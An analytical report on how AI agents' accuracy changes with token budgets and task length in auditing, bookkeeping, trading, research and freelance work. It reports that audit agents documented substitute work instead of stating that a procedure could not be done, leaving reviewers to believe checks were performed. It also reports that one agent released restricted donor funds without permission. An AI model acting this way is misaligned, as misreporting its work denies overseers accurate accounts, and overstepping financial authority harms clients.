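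An agent can pass 96% of the checks and still fail nearly a third of the workpapers because a workpaper passes only if it passes every check. Ten independent checks at 95.8% each would all succeed 65% of the time, close to the observed 69%. If a reviewer examined 50 equally difficult points instead of ten, only 12% of the workpapers would be free of errors. The real figure could be higher, since the checks focus on important entries, but Huang and colleagues warn that a workpaper can pass and still contain errors elsewhere.

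Ten models also had to review and correct completed workpapers, 29% of which had originally passed. After review by Opus 5.5, 62% passed, slightly below the 69% it achieved when starting from a blank workpaper. GPT-6 Astra raised the share only to 33%, compared with 44% from a blank one. Each review was run only once, so the figures are uncertain. Still, a client with money for a second look might learn more by having an agent prepare the workpaper again independently and asking a person to examine the differences, though this would not reveal errors common to both versions.

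### Larger budgets for bookkeeping

The closest thing to a token-budget comparison comes from bookkeeping, which produces the records that auditors later examine. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) describes a test by Mercor, which builds AI evaluations, and the finance software company Ramp. The test's 160 tasks include matching two sets of records and preparing month-end entries.

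Five models attempted the tasks with budgets of $1, $5, $10 and $50 each. Benchek and colleagues used each model's prices to convert the budgets into token limits, and told the agents how many tokens they had left. The gains below are percentage-point increases in the share of grading criteria met.

| Model | Tokens for $1 | Gain from $1 to $5 | Gain from $5 to $50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 71,000 | 30.4 | 13.0 |
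| GPT-5.6 Sol | 74,000 | 11.2 | 1.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 185,000 | 5.4 | 3.7 |
| Grok 4.5 | 208,000 | 3.5 | −0.7 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 645,000 | 4.1 | 0.5 |

Most models gained little after $5. Fable 5 is the exception, but much of the difference comes from its higher price per token. It met roughly 48.5% of the criteria with about 714,000 tokens, which cost $10, while Muse Spark met 47.2% with 645,000 tokens, which cost $1. Comparing the two by dollars alone would greatly exaggerate the difference in how much compute they needed.

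The $50 limit affected at most 17% of any model's runs. The other runs ended because the agent considered its work finished. In a separate comparison of three models, a limit of 5 million tokens gave slightly better scores than no limit. Benchek and colleagues suggest that a visible limit encourages agents to settle on an answer, while agents without a limit continue past their best answer.

In the main test, Fable 5 met 56% of the criteria but completed only 9.5% of tasks perfectly on a single attempt. The highest pass@8 for any model was 21.5%, and the highest pass^8 was 2.6%. These rates are low partly because the developers selected tasks that earlier models found difficult. The budget comparison reports only partial credit, so it doesn't show whether larger budgets led to more perfectly completed tasks.

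The agents' mistakes help explain why extra tokens did little. For the three best models, 59 to 79% of the failures examined were reasoning errors, and none came from failing to use the tools. Agents often found the right documents but misapplied them. In one case, Fable 5 treated a program director's report as written permission from a donor and released $15,000 of restricted money. The accounts may still balance after such an error, so the agent has no reason to recheck its work.

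### Errors that carry over

Bookkeeping errors also carry forward, because each month's closing balance is the next month's opening balance. In 2025, Penrose Labs' AccountingBench test had models keep a real software company's books for a year. *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* (Public Accountant, 2025) reports that the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of a human accountant's after the first month, but the gap later exceeded 15%, or about half a million dollars.

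An error of 1% each month in the same direction would add up to 12% over a year. The larger gap suggests that the models did worse in later months. Penrose Labs reported that the models sometimes recorded transactions before they understood the source data, then had trouble correcting the entries and eventually gave up.

Those models are long out of date, but newer ones have a similar problem in other work with many dependent steps. *LongDS-Bench* (2026) examined long data-analysis sessions and attributed 52% of GPT-5.4's failures to problems of memory, tracking or earlier mistakes. Across the tested models, the most common of these was a step that was correct in itself but used a wrong earlier result. Using more tokens on December's accounts won't correct a wrong entry from January unless something prompts the agent to recheck it. Comparing the books with bank statements every month would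 reveal cash errors, but not payments recorded in the wrong category.

### What auditing standards ask of evidence

Auditing standards require enough relevant and reliable evidence to give reasonable assurance, which is high but not absolute confidence, that the accounts contain no material misstatement. A misstatement is material if it could influence the decisions of people who use the accounts. A document from an independent source, such as a bank, is generally more reliable than one the client prepared.

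The standards don't set a minimum accuracy rate, so a benchmark score can't show whether an agent meets them. The kinds of mistakes agents make are more informative. In Huang and colleagues' study, auditors examined the agents' workpapers and found that some agents confirmed customer payments from the client's own report instead of a bank statement. Some looked only at the most obvious document and concluded that the information didn't exist, although another file contained it.

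Agents also tended not to leave items open. One procedure required them to examine transactions from after the end of the year, but the files didn't include any. Agents documented work on transactions from the year itself instead of recording that they couldn't perform the procedure. This is more serious than an ordinary gap because a reviewer may believe the check was done. The study doesn't break these mistakes down by effort setting, so it is unclear whether more reasoning reduces them.

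Older tests found related weaknesses. According to Panda, models in *AuditBench* could identify errors in financial statements but struggled to explain them or cite the relevant accounting standard. *FinAuditing* (2025) found that GPT-4o and other models had trouble connecting information across several company filings.

A complete audit also requires all its workpapers to be right. Each fictional audit had seven or eight, so an agent with a 69% pass rate would get them all right only 5 to 8% of the time if failures were independent. Professionals therefore need to review agents' work, but this doesn't prove that agents are less accurate than junior auditors, whose work is also reviewed. Huang and colleagues had too few workpapers completed by people to estimate human accuracy.

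### A rough horizon for workpapers

Huang and colleagues give auditors' estimated times and the average pass rates of 11 models for each type of workpaper, though they don't fit a time horizon.

| Workpaper | Estimated human time | Average pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness of accounting entries | 2–4 hours | 95% |
| Fixed assets | 2–4 hours | 54% |
| Cash | 3–5 hours | 56% |
| Debt | 3–5 hours | 52% |
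| Accounts payable | 4–6 hours | 68% |
| Accounts receivable | 6–10 hours | 4% |
| Entries with a high risk of error | 6–10 hours | 17% |
| Revenue | 8–12 hours | 8% |

A logistic curve through the middle of each time range gives a 50% horizon of about 4.5 hours and a slope of about 3.5. The 80% horizon would be about 3 hours. The curve is much steeper than those for METR's tasks, which have slopes of around 1, so success falls sharply between the shorter and longer workpapers.

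If GPT-6 Astra has the same slope, its pass rates imply a 50% horizon of about 3 hours at low effort and 7.5 hours at maximum effort. The horizon's elasticity with respect to cost would then be about 0.5, a little below the 0.60 to 0.65 from AISI's hacking tasks.

These numbers are only a first guess. The curve is based on eight types of workpaper, and the three longest may be difficult because of the work they involve rather than their length. Among the five shorter types, longer workpapers don't have consistently lower pass rates. The human times also leave out senior review and waiting for the client's answers, so even a well-measured horizon would apply to preparing workpapers, not to completing an audit.

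## Where do the predictions fail outside software?

The predictions fail where the time a task takes a person poorly predicts how hard it is for an AI, and where an agent can't tell whether its work is good. There were already signs of the first problem in the audit workpapers: among the five shorter types, the longer ones weren't consistently harder.

### When longer tasks aren't harder

A time horizon is useful only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for an AI. In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* tested this using public results from nine benchmarks, which covered tasks such as science questions, competition mathematics, computer use, video and self-driving. It measured how much the odds of success fall each time a task's length doubles. On METR's own software tasks, the odds fell by a factor of about 1.8. METR considered a horizon meaningless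 if the factor was below 1.28 for more than half the models.

Video question answering failed this test. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 81.7% of questions about videos under 2 minutes long and 67.4% of questions about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If the typical lengths were 1 minute and 45 minutes, the odds of a correct answer fell by a factor of only 1.15 each time the length doubled. With such a slow decline, the 80% horizon would be about 2 minutes and the 50% horizon over 1,000 minutes. Neither figure would help a client with questions about a half-hour video, which the model would answer correctly about 70% of the time.

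METR also checked whether irrelevant footage explained the flat curve. It ran GPT-4o-mini on 3,000 questions from CG-Bench, a test in which the parts of each video needed for the answer are marked. Accuracy fell by about 0.9 percentage points each time the length of the relevant footage doubled, though the true change could be zero. METR suspects that a question about a long video takes about as many steps as one about a short video, whereas a longer software task usually has more steps that must all succeed.

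Even within software, a plausible measure of a job's size can predict its difficulty poorly. On SWE-Lancer, a test built from freelance programming jobs, a job's price didn't predict whether OpenAI's o1 could do it.

Where task length did predict difficulty, the horizons still differed greatly between fields. Models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes in software, science questions and mathematics contests, but only a minute or two when operating a computer by sight. In the developers' analysis of one computer-use test, inaccurate mouse clicks accounted for 75% of the failures examined, and longer planning wouldn't fix those. Horizons doubled about every 20 months in self-driving, compared with every 2 to 6 months in software and reasoning. These horizons are long out of date, but they show why a curve measured on software can't simply be reused for other work.

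Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) compared fields more directly in *Beyond pass@1*. They wrote 396 tasks in software, web research and document processing, with 33 tasks for each combination of field and length. Ten open models attempted each task three times. The table shows the average share of the work completed correctly, with parts weighted by importance.

| Estimated human time | Software | Web research | Document processing |
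|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 minutes | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| 5–30 minutes | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| 30–120 minutes | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Over 120 minutes | 0.44 | 0.63 | 0.71 |

As tasks got longer, the software score fell by half, while the document score barely changed. Document tasks were the hardest of the short tasks and the easiest of the long ones, so a curve fitted to the software results would have predicted too high a score for short document tasks and too low a score for long ones.

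The number of steps an agent needs explains much of this. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only 4 to 8 tool calls, compared with 15 to 25 for a software task of the same length. Someone merging customer records from several spreadsheets spends most of the time reading and copying, which an agent can do with one short script.

The models lost about a quarter of the credit even on document tasks of under five minutes, so a flat curve doesn't mean the work is dependable. Splitting a long document job into short ones therefore wouldn't help a client much, and could leave the client worse off if every piece had to be right.

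The token budget may have exaggerated the contrast between software and document tasks. Khanal and colleagues stopped each run after 120,000 input tokens. If each turn added 1,000 tokens and the agent reread the whole record every time, it would reach that limit in about 15 turns. A document task would be finished by then, but many software tasks would not. The study didn't vary the budget, so it can't show how much of the drop a larger one would have prevented. It did test giving agents a scratchpad for notes, which didn't improve any of the ten models' scores on long tasks.

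### When more reasoning doesn't raise the score

Larger budgets hardly helped on medical questions, and extra tokens may also be wasted on share trading. Trading has a clear measure of success, but the results come days later and depend heavily on events that nobody could have predicted from the information available.

In *The Price of Thought*, Chen and Wang (2026) had three small models rank 100 US stocks on each of 241 trading days in 2024. A simulated portfolio bought the ten highest-ranked stocks, bet against the ten lowest and held each position for five days. The models received price statistics, news with company names, or news with the names removed. Each comparison varied only the amount of reasoning.

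Chen and Wang compared the lowest available reasoning setting with the next one up for each combination of the three models and three kinds of information. None of the nine comparisons showed a reliable gain after trading costs. The estimates ranged from a loss of 1.1 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) a day to a gain of 6.2.

The extra reasoning may still have been useful. The study's 808,800 predictions combine into one portfolio return per day, so each comparison rests on only 241 observations. Even the most precise comparison had a margin of error of about 4.3 basis points a day, or roughly 11% a year. Chen and Wang considered a gain of 0.25 basis points a day worthwhile. Reducing the margin of error to that size would take about 300 times as many trading days, or nearly 300 years. A coding agent can learn in seconds whether a change worked, but a trading agent would face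 the same noise as the researchers.

The clearest negative result came from DeepSeek-Flash. Chen and Wang repeated its trades three times on 48 of the dates, using news without company names. Low reasoning reduced returns by 9 basis points a day compared with no reasoning, and all three repetitions showed a loss. But the repetitions share the same market movements, so they aren't independent evidence. This was also one of nine such repeated comparisons. If the nine were independent, chance alone would produce at least one result this extreme about one time in eight. Over the full year, the estimated effect for the same model and news was slightly positive.

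The settings also led to very different amounts of computation. GPT-5.6 Luna averaged only about 90 reasoning tokens per request on its low setting, although each request covered 25 stocks. DeepSeek averaged about 22,000 with reasoning on. The GPT results therefore barely test the effect of extra compute. DeepSeek's results are a better test, and even its maximum setting showed no reliable advantage over no reasoning.

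None of these models could look anything up, but agents with a more elaborate process have also struggled to beat simple rules. *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training* (Wang, 2026) tested single replies and agents that worked in stages, before 598 earnings announcements and after 409 price falls that followed bad news. Before announcements, the agents mostly bought, and they earned about as much as they would have by always buying. After bad news, none chose better than a rule of always buying.

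The agents may have had few profitable trades to find, because news reaches share prices within minutes. An agent can understand a headline perfectly and still be too late to profit from it. In contrast, a software fault usually has a fix that a long enough search could find.

Other financial work can benefit from dividing the same number of tokens among a team of agents. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of agent team across 180 combinations of model, team structure and task, with matched token budgets. On financial analysis, a team with a coordinator scored 80.9% higher than a single agent in relative terms. On a planning game where each step depended on earlier ones, every kind of team did 39 to 70% worse than a single agent.

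Financial analysis is easy to divide because one agent can examine a company's revenue while another examines its debts, and the coordinator can combine the results. In the planning game, each agent needs information about what the others have done, so the team uses tokens on messages that leave out some detail. Independent agents also amplified errors 17-fold compared with a single agent, while teams whose coordinator reviewed the work amplified them about 4-fold.

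Teams generally stopped helping once a single agent could succeed on more than about 45% of tasks. The large gain on financial analysis may therefore shrink as single agents improve. Kim and colleagues predicted scores from features of the task and team, which explained about half of the variation. Their method still picked the best structure for 87% of the held-out combinations, so it was more useful for choosing a structure than for predicting scores.

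### When success depends on judgment

An agent can't use extra tokens to correct mistakes it doesn't recognize. Kinniment and colleagues included some tasks that pose this problem in METR's November 2026 update, alongside the verifiable tasks used to estimate the 3.6-month doubling time.

In one task, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to score. According to Newsroom America, the researchers considered none of the designs useful. But METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas models from a year earlier had been clearly below it. In another task, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

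Poor judgment also limits how much repeated attempts can help, as any weak verifier would. If one evaluation design in ten is useful, and a model checking them accepts 70% of the useful ones and 40% of the rest, only 16% of the accepted designs would be useful. Feedback would also be slow, because a flaw in an evaluation may not show until someone has run it on several models.

In June, METR (2026) observed a similar weakness in Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The model solved some software tasks that no public model had solved in METR's tests, but on an open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. A larger budget could let an agent pursue the wrong measure for longer.

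There is little evidence on tasks that require judgment. Faisal notes that METR's suite contains few of them and that most of its human completion times are estimates. Newsroom America reports that METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. Going from clearly below a standard to borderline above it within a year could be fast progress, but such ratings can't be converted into a doubling time.

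METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.1 in September using an open-ended research task called Sunlight and a test of conceptual argument, but it based its assessment mainly on other information, including Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks. Judgment tasks are hard to score in large numbers, so even evaluators who consider them important have to rely heavily on tests that are easier to run.

Records of everyday work avoid some of this problem. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how agents perform on research inside the company. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents completed 46% of research tasks that take people two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the process of running trained models. An average over many kinds of task can therefore be a poor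 predictor for any one of them in software, as it is in other fields.

The success rates were also lower than METR's original tasks would suggest. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons on real work at OpenAI and Google with estimates extrapolated from METR's trend. The extrapolated 80% horizons were 33 times as long as the horizons on real work at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. Faisal gives Naam's figures for real work as about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and 9 minutes at Google.

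Those ratios are uncertain, partly because Naam estimated the METR horizons from the models' scores on a general index of AI ability instead of using direct measurements by METR. Critics also objected that some of the real tasks may have been impossible, which would greatly shorten the measured 80% horizon. If 15% of tasks are impossible, an agent needs to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. With a slope of 1, that requirement alone makes the 80% horizon four times shorter.

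A client who looked only at the 50% horizon in the OpenAI figures would miss how much shorter the 80% horizon is. If the 46% success rate and the 16-minute 80% horizon describe the same kind of work, the logistic curve gives a 50% horizon of a little over 2 hours, about eight times as long. The usual ratio on METR's tasks was four to six. Impossible tasks, vague instructions or missing information could each produce this wider gap, because they make some short tasks fail for reasons unrelated to their length.

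### When the instructions leave out what the client expects

A test can remove much of this uncertainty by giving the agent clear instructions and the right files. OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) does so for tasks from 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and engineers. Professionals based the tasks on their own work, and other experts compared an AI's result with a professional's without knowing which was which.

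The best model in the original study, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional in 47.6% of comparisons. In December 2025, OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2. More reasoning effort also improved results in the original study, so compute can also help with work that a program can't check.

But GPT-5 did worse when OpenAI removed some of the context from the instructions. The reduced instructions are closer to the way many clients assign work. A manager who asks for "the usual quarterly presentation" expects a certain length and style, and an agent that has never seen an earlier presentation can't work these out by reasoning for longer. Looking through old files or asking the manager would help more.

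The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on 240 freelance projects in areas such as architecture, product design and animation. The median project took a human 11.5 hours. Evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least equal to the freelancer's. The best agent, Manus, met this standard on 2.5% of projects, and GPT-5 on 1.7%.

GPT-5's horizon curve from software predicts success on roughly 20% of tasks lasting 11.5 hours, more than ten times its actual rate. Much of that difference probably comes from the need to work with images, video and 3D models. About 46% of failures involved poor quality, 36% incomplete work and 18% corrupt or unusable files, with some overlap. Extra tokens might prevent many of the file failures, since an agent could find an unusable file by opening it, but recognizing that an animation looks amateurish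 is harder.

Mercor's *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen and colleagues, 2026) consists of 480 tasks in investment banking, consulting and corporate law. The agent has to find what it needs among a project's files and messages, and passes a task only if its work meets every criterion. In the original results from January 2026, the best agent passed 24.0% of tasks on a single attempt.

All these scores come from older models, and they measure different things. An expert in a GDPval comparison can prefer a report that contains a mistake, because the professional's version has a worse one. Under the APEX rules, the same mistake could fail the whole task. A rise from 48% to 71% in such comparisons therefore can't be converted into a rise in the share of work a client could use unchanged.

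### Can rubrics and model graders replace tests?

Rubrics and model graders may make it possible to score part of the work outside software, including open-ended reports. A rubric is a list of criteria for judging a result, and a model grader is a language model that applies the criteria or compares two results. More reasoning helped greatly on the audit workpapers described earlier, which graders judged against detailed criteria, although the agents there also had written procedures to follow.

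OpenAI's automated grader for GDPval agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. The grader is therefore a reasonable substitute for one more expert when comparing models over hundreds of tasks, but it is much less useful for choosing the best result on a particular task.

Suppose an agent produces acceptable work half the time and makes two independent attempts. If exactly one is acceptable, a grader chooses it 66% of the time. The client then receives acceptable work 58% of the time, compared with 50% from a single attempt and 75% with a perfect grader. The grader captures only about a third of the possible benefit from the second attempt. The 66% figure is the grader's rate of agreement with experts, which only approximates its chance of choosing correctly because experts often disagree with each other.

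High agreement between evaluators can also be misleading. Evaluators in the Remote Labor Index agreed on about 94% of judgments, but they rejected nearly every project. Two evaluators who each accepted 2.5% of projects at random would agree 95% of the time. Testing whether evaluators share a standard requires borderline projects, and few agents had produced any.

Agents can also create some of their own feedback. OpenAI told GPT-5 to convert its finished GDPval documents into images and inspect them for layout errors, among other checks. This raised the share of comparisons it won by about 5 percentage points. The extra tokens helped because they gave the model information it couldn't have gotten by rereading the text, such as that a chart covered half a page.

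Rubrics could have a larger effect through training. Newsroom America explains that companies find reinforcement learning hard to apply where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm. A good rubric provides a quick score, so models might learn to use long compute budgets on reports and designs, much as they did on code. But a rubric covers only what its writers thought to include. A model trained to satisfy a consultant's checklist could learn to mention every risk on it without recognizing which one should stop the project.

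METR's 2025 comparison suggests that models may improve quickly in fields where they are now weak. Horizons for computer use were about two years behind those for software and reasoning, but they were growing at a similar rate. METR warned that it had data on few fields with short horizons. It also expects benchmarks to be easier than real work in the same field, because models improve more easily through training on tasks that are easy to run and score.

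Expert comparisons could help distinguish better work from higher rubric scores. Evaluators would have the same agent do each task twice, once with a small token budget and once with a large one, then ask experts which result they would rather send to a client, without showing them the rubric or the budgets. If the rubric scores rose with the budget but the experts had no preference, the extra tokens would have raised the scores without improving the work.
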